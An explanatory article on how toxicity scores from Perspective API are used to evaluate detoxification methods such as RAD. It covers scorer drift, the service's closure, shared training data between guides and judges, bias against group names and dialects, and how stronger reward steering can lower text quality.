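Mixing old and new scores can reverse a conclusion. Yidou-Weng and colleagues list PPLM's 0.520 next to 0.385 for unguided GPT-2, which suggests that PPLM increased toxicity by about a third. When Deng and Raffel scored both with the same version of the scorer, PPLM lowered toxicity slightly, from 0.384 to 0.376.

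No single factor can correct such a table, because the scores change by different amounts for different methods. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored UDDIA, a 2022 method that adjusts the model's output during generation, and its average maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236 only months after publication. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA now looked more toxic than before, and DAPT looked less toxic.

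Rescoring also changed the rankings of language models. HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time, kept the score each model received when it joined. When HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts of all 37 models. On HELM's main toxicity measure, the scores of 13 models changed and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, while a Microsoft model dropped two places although its score stayed the same.

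The drift wasn't constant. RAD-V's scores barely changed between 2023 and 2024, so comparisons between those years are probably safe for this kind of text, but only rescoring could confirm that. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their generated texts with the date of scoring, rescore older texts before comparing methods, and treat results as not comparable if the texts weren't published.

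### What the closure makes irreproducible

Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, and offers no help with moving to another tool. It stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026.

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to check a published score or rescore a text. Developers of a new detoxification method will have no Perspective score to compare with RAD's 0.148. They could run another classifier on both methods' continuations, but only if someone has kept RAD's or can generate them again.

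Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use it to check how closely another classifier's scores match Perspective's, but it won't include scores for text from future models. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only for historical comparison. For new evaluations, they prefer human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights.

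They also set out ten requirements for a successor. Every result should refer to a fixed version that others can cite, and outsiders should be able to inspect the weights, the training data and the annotation rules. The score should reflect how much people agree about a text, and the tool should account for who is speaking to whom. Several institutions should pay for it, so that the service can continue if one of them leaves.

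According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier has both reliable versioning and a clearly stated scope. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Llama Guard, a model with public weights, lets users define harmful content in the prompt, but prompts rarely have version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release its old models, which would let researchers reproduce past scores directly. They haven't built a successor, so their requirements remain untested.

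Troshin and colleagues evaluated RAD with an open classifier and found the same relative results as with Perspective. At β = 100, however, the open classifier gave RAD-V a toxic rate of 0.052, compared with 0.005 from Perspective, so RAD's toxic rate is hard to interpret without knowing which classifier was used.

### Guides and judges with the same training data

RAD's toxicity reward model was trained on comments that Jigsaw released, and Jigsaw's own service then scored RAD's output. The sentiment reward model and the classifier that scored its output were both trained on SST-2. In each case, the reward model and the scoring model may make the same mistakes. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a film plot but a complaint about a car's brakes. If both sentiment models learned from SST-2's film reviews that the word is positive, the reward model will favor it in a text about cars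 and the classifier will score this as a success.

PPO, Quark and TIDE are more closely linked to Perspective than RAD is, because they use Perspective's own scores. LTLA's guide also learned from those scores. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the field, in which the same tool is used to label training data and then to evaluate the models trained on it. They give DExperts as an example, but its toxicity experts learned from comments labeled by people, so its link to Perspective is about as close as RAD's.

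Scoring with a different classifier can reveal such an advantage, but that classifier may also be biased. TIDE's lead over RAD on GPT-2 Large nearly vanished when Detoxify scored the outputs, which suggests that part of the lead came from optimising against Perspective. But Detoxify was trained on comments from three Jigsaw competitions, and RAD's training comments also come from a Jigsaw competition, so the switch may have removed an advantage for TIDE and given one to RAD.

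The sentiment judge is also limited because it labels every continuation positive or negative, even one that only states a fact. The positive rate can therefore rise when neutral continuations shift just enough to be labeled positive, even if they don't sound positive to a reader.

### Agreement with human readers

Deng and Raffel report no human ratings, and Troshin and colleagues' main experiments also rely on automatic measures. So evidence on how well these scores match human judgement has to come from other work.

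Hartmann and colleagues cite Gervais and colleagues (2025), who checked Perspective against human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective's F1 score was at most 0.33 at any threshold, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that were flagged. This result is a serious warning for researchers who use the toxicity score to measure political incivility, but it is weaker evidence about how well the score works on GPT-2's continuations, because incivility and toxicity are different concepts.

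*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings for detoxified language models. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained.

False alarms would explain this result. If every continuation has the same independent chance of being flagged, Deng and Raffel's toxic rates imply that Perspective flagged about 1.2% of unguided GPT-2 continuations and 0.02% of RAD's at β = 100. If Perspective wrongly flagged one harmless continuation in 10,000, those errors would make up less than 1% of the flagged unguided texts but half of the flagged RAD texts. As steering improves, the toxic rate depends more on Perspective's false alarms, so small differences between the best methods may have little to do with toxicity.

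Hartmann and colleagues cite findings that Perspective also systematically misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. A guide trained on similar comments may miss the same texts, in which case neither the steering nor the test would detect them.

### Group names and dialects

In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Later studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that it flags African-American English and content by LGBTQ people too often. The causes are hard to trace because Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were.

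The errors also vary by language. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found significantly higher toxicity scores for German text than for other languages across several datasets. In another study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Since the standard toxicity test uses English prompts, its results can't establish how well a guide would work in other languages.

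A biased reward model can do more harm than a biased measurement, because the sampling rule exponentiates its errors. Suppose two candidates are equally harmless, but the reward model gives the one that names a minority group a reward 0.1 lower. The group's name then loses odds against the other word as follows:

| Steering strength β | Factor by which the odds fall |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 20 |
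| 100 | 22,000 |

At β = 100, the text almost never names the group at that point. If Perspective has the same bias, avoiding the group's name also improves the toxicity score.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested for this kind of damage in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They gave detoxified models inputs in different dialects and with different group names, then judged the output with automatic measures and human raters. Detoxification made the models less useful, especially on African-American English and text that mentions minorities. They traced the problem to accidental associations in the toxicity datasets, such as between a group's name and abuse.

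They didn't test RAD, which appeared two years later. RAD's training comments come from a Jigsaw competition on this bias, but its loss only measures the error in the toxicity label and has no term for treating groups alike. The standard toxicity test wouldn't detect the problem either, because it averages over all prompts and doesn't compare results for different groups.

### When a higher reward means worse text

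As β increases, the expected predicted reward at a given step can't fall, but the quality of the text can. Let $q_\beta$ be RAD's distribution over the candidates, $r$ the predicted reward and $g$ the quality a reader would assign. Differentiating the expected values gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\beta}[r] = \mathrm{Var}_{q_\beta}(r), \qquad \frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\beta}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{q_\beta}(g, r)$$

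Variance is never negative, so the expected reward keeps rising until only the highest-reward candidates are left. The expected quality rises only while the covariance is positive, meaning that higher rewards tend to go with better words among the candidates that still have a real chance of being chosen.

In the following invented example, the reward model correctly gives an insult a low reward but slightly overrates a harmless word that doesn't fit the sentence.

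| Candidate | Base probability | Predicted reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ordinary word | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Misplaced word | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

| β | Expected reward | Expected quality | Probability of the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.86 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.47 | about 0 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.30 | about 0 |

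Moderate steering removes the insult and nearly doubles the quality. Stronger steering then only amplifies the guide's error of 0.05, and at β = 100 the text is slightly worse than without a guide. A toxicity score would not show this decline, because the misplaced word isn't toxic.

Stronger steering also adds less reward per unit of divergence from the base model. As β increases, the KL divergence grows at the rate $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{q_\beta}(r)$, so one more unit of divergence adds only $1/\beta$ to the expected reward. When β is large, errors in the reward model can easily cancel this gain.

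Other decoding-time methods can also improve a score while making the text worse. For example, CausalDetox's strongest shift nearly eliminated toxicity but greatly reduced fluency.

RAD's perplexity rises under strong steering, which provides some warning, but low perplexity doesn't guarantee good text. In Yidou-Weng and colleagues' GPT-2 results, perplexity is 12.97 with FUDGE and 25.57 without a guide, but Dist-2 is also lower with FUDGE, at 0.78 compared with 0.87. They suspect that methods with this pattern write repetitive, safe continuations, although different sampling settings could also contribute. Finding where stronger steering starts to make RAD's text worse would require human ratings at several values of β.

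### Rare failures and polite harm

RAD makes toxic text less likely but can't rule it out, because each of the k candidates keeps some probability and sometimes all of them are bad. If 0.02% of continuations were flagged, a million continuations of harmless prompts would still include about 200 toxic texts. Prompts that invite abuse would probably produce more.

Toxicity is only one kind of harm. A courteous message can contain dangerous medical advice, ask for a bank password or argue that some group deserves fewer rights. Troshin and colleagues warn that a very low toxicity score doesn't mean a text is safe, and that reducing toxicity might introduce other harms. RAD's toxicity guide isn't trained to detect whether a claim is true or a request is honest. If two candidates lead to the same false claim and one sounds ruder, RAD favours the polite version, which readers may find easier to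 believe.
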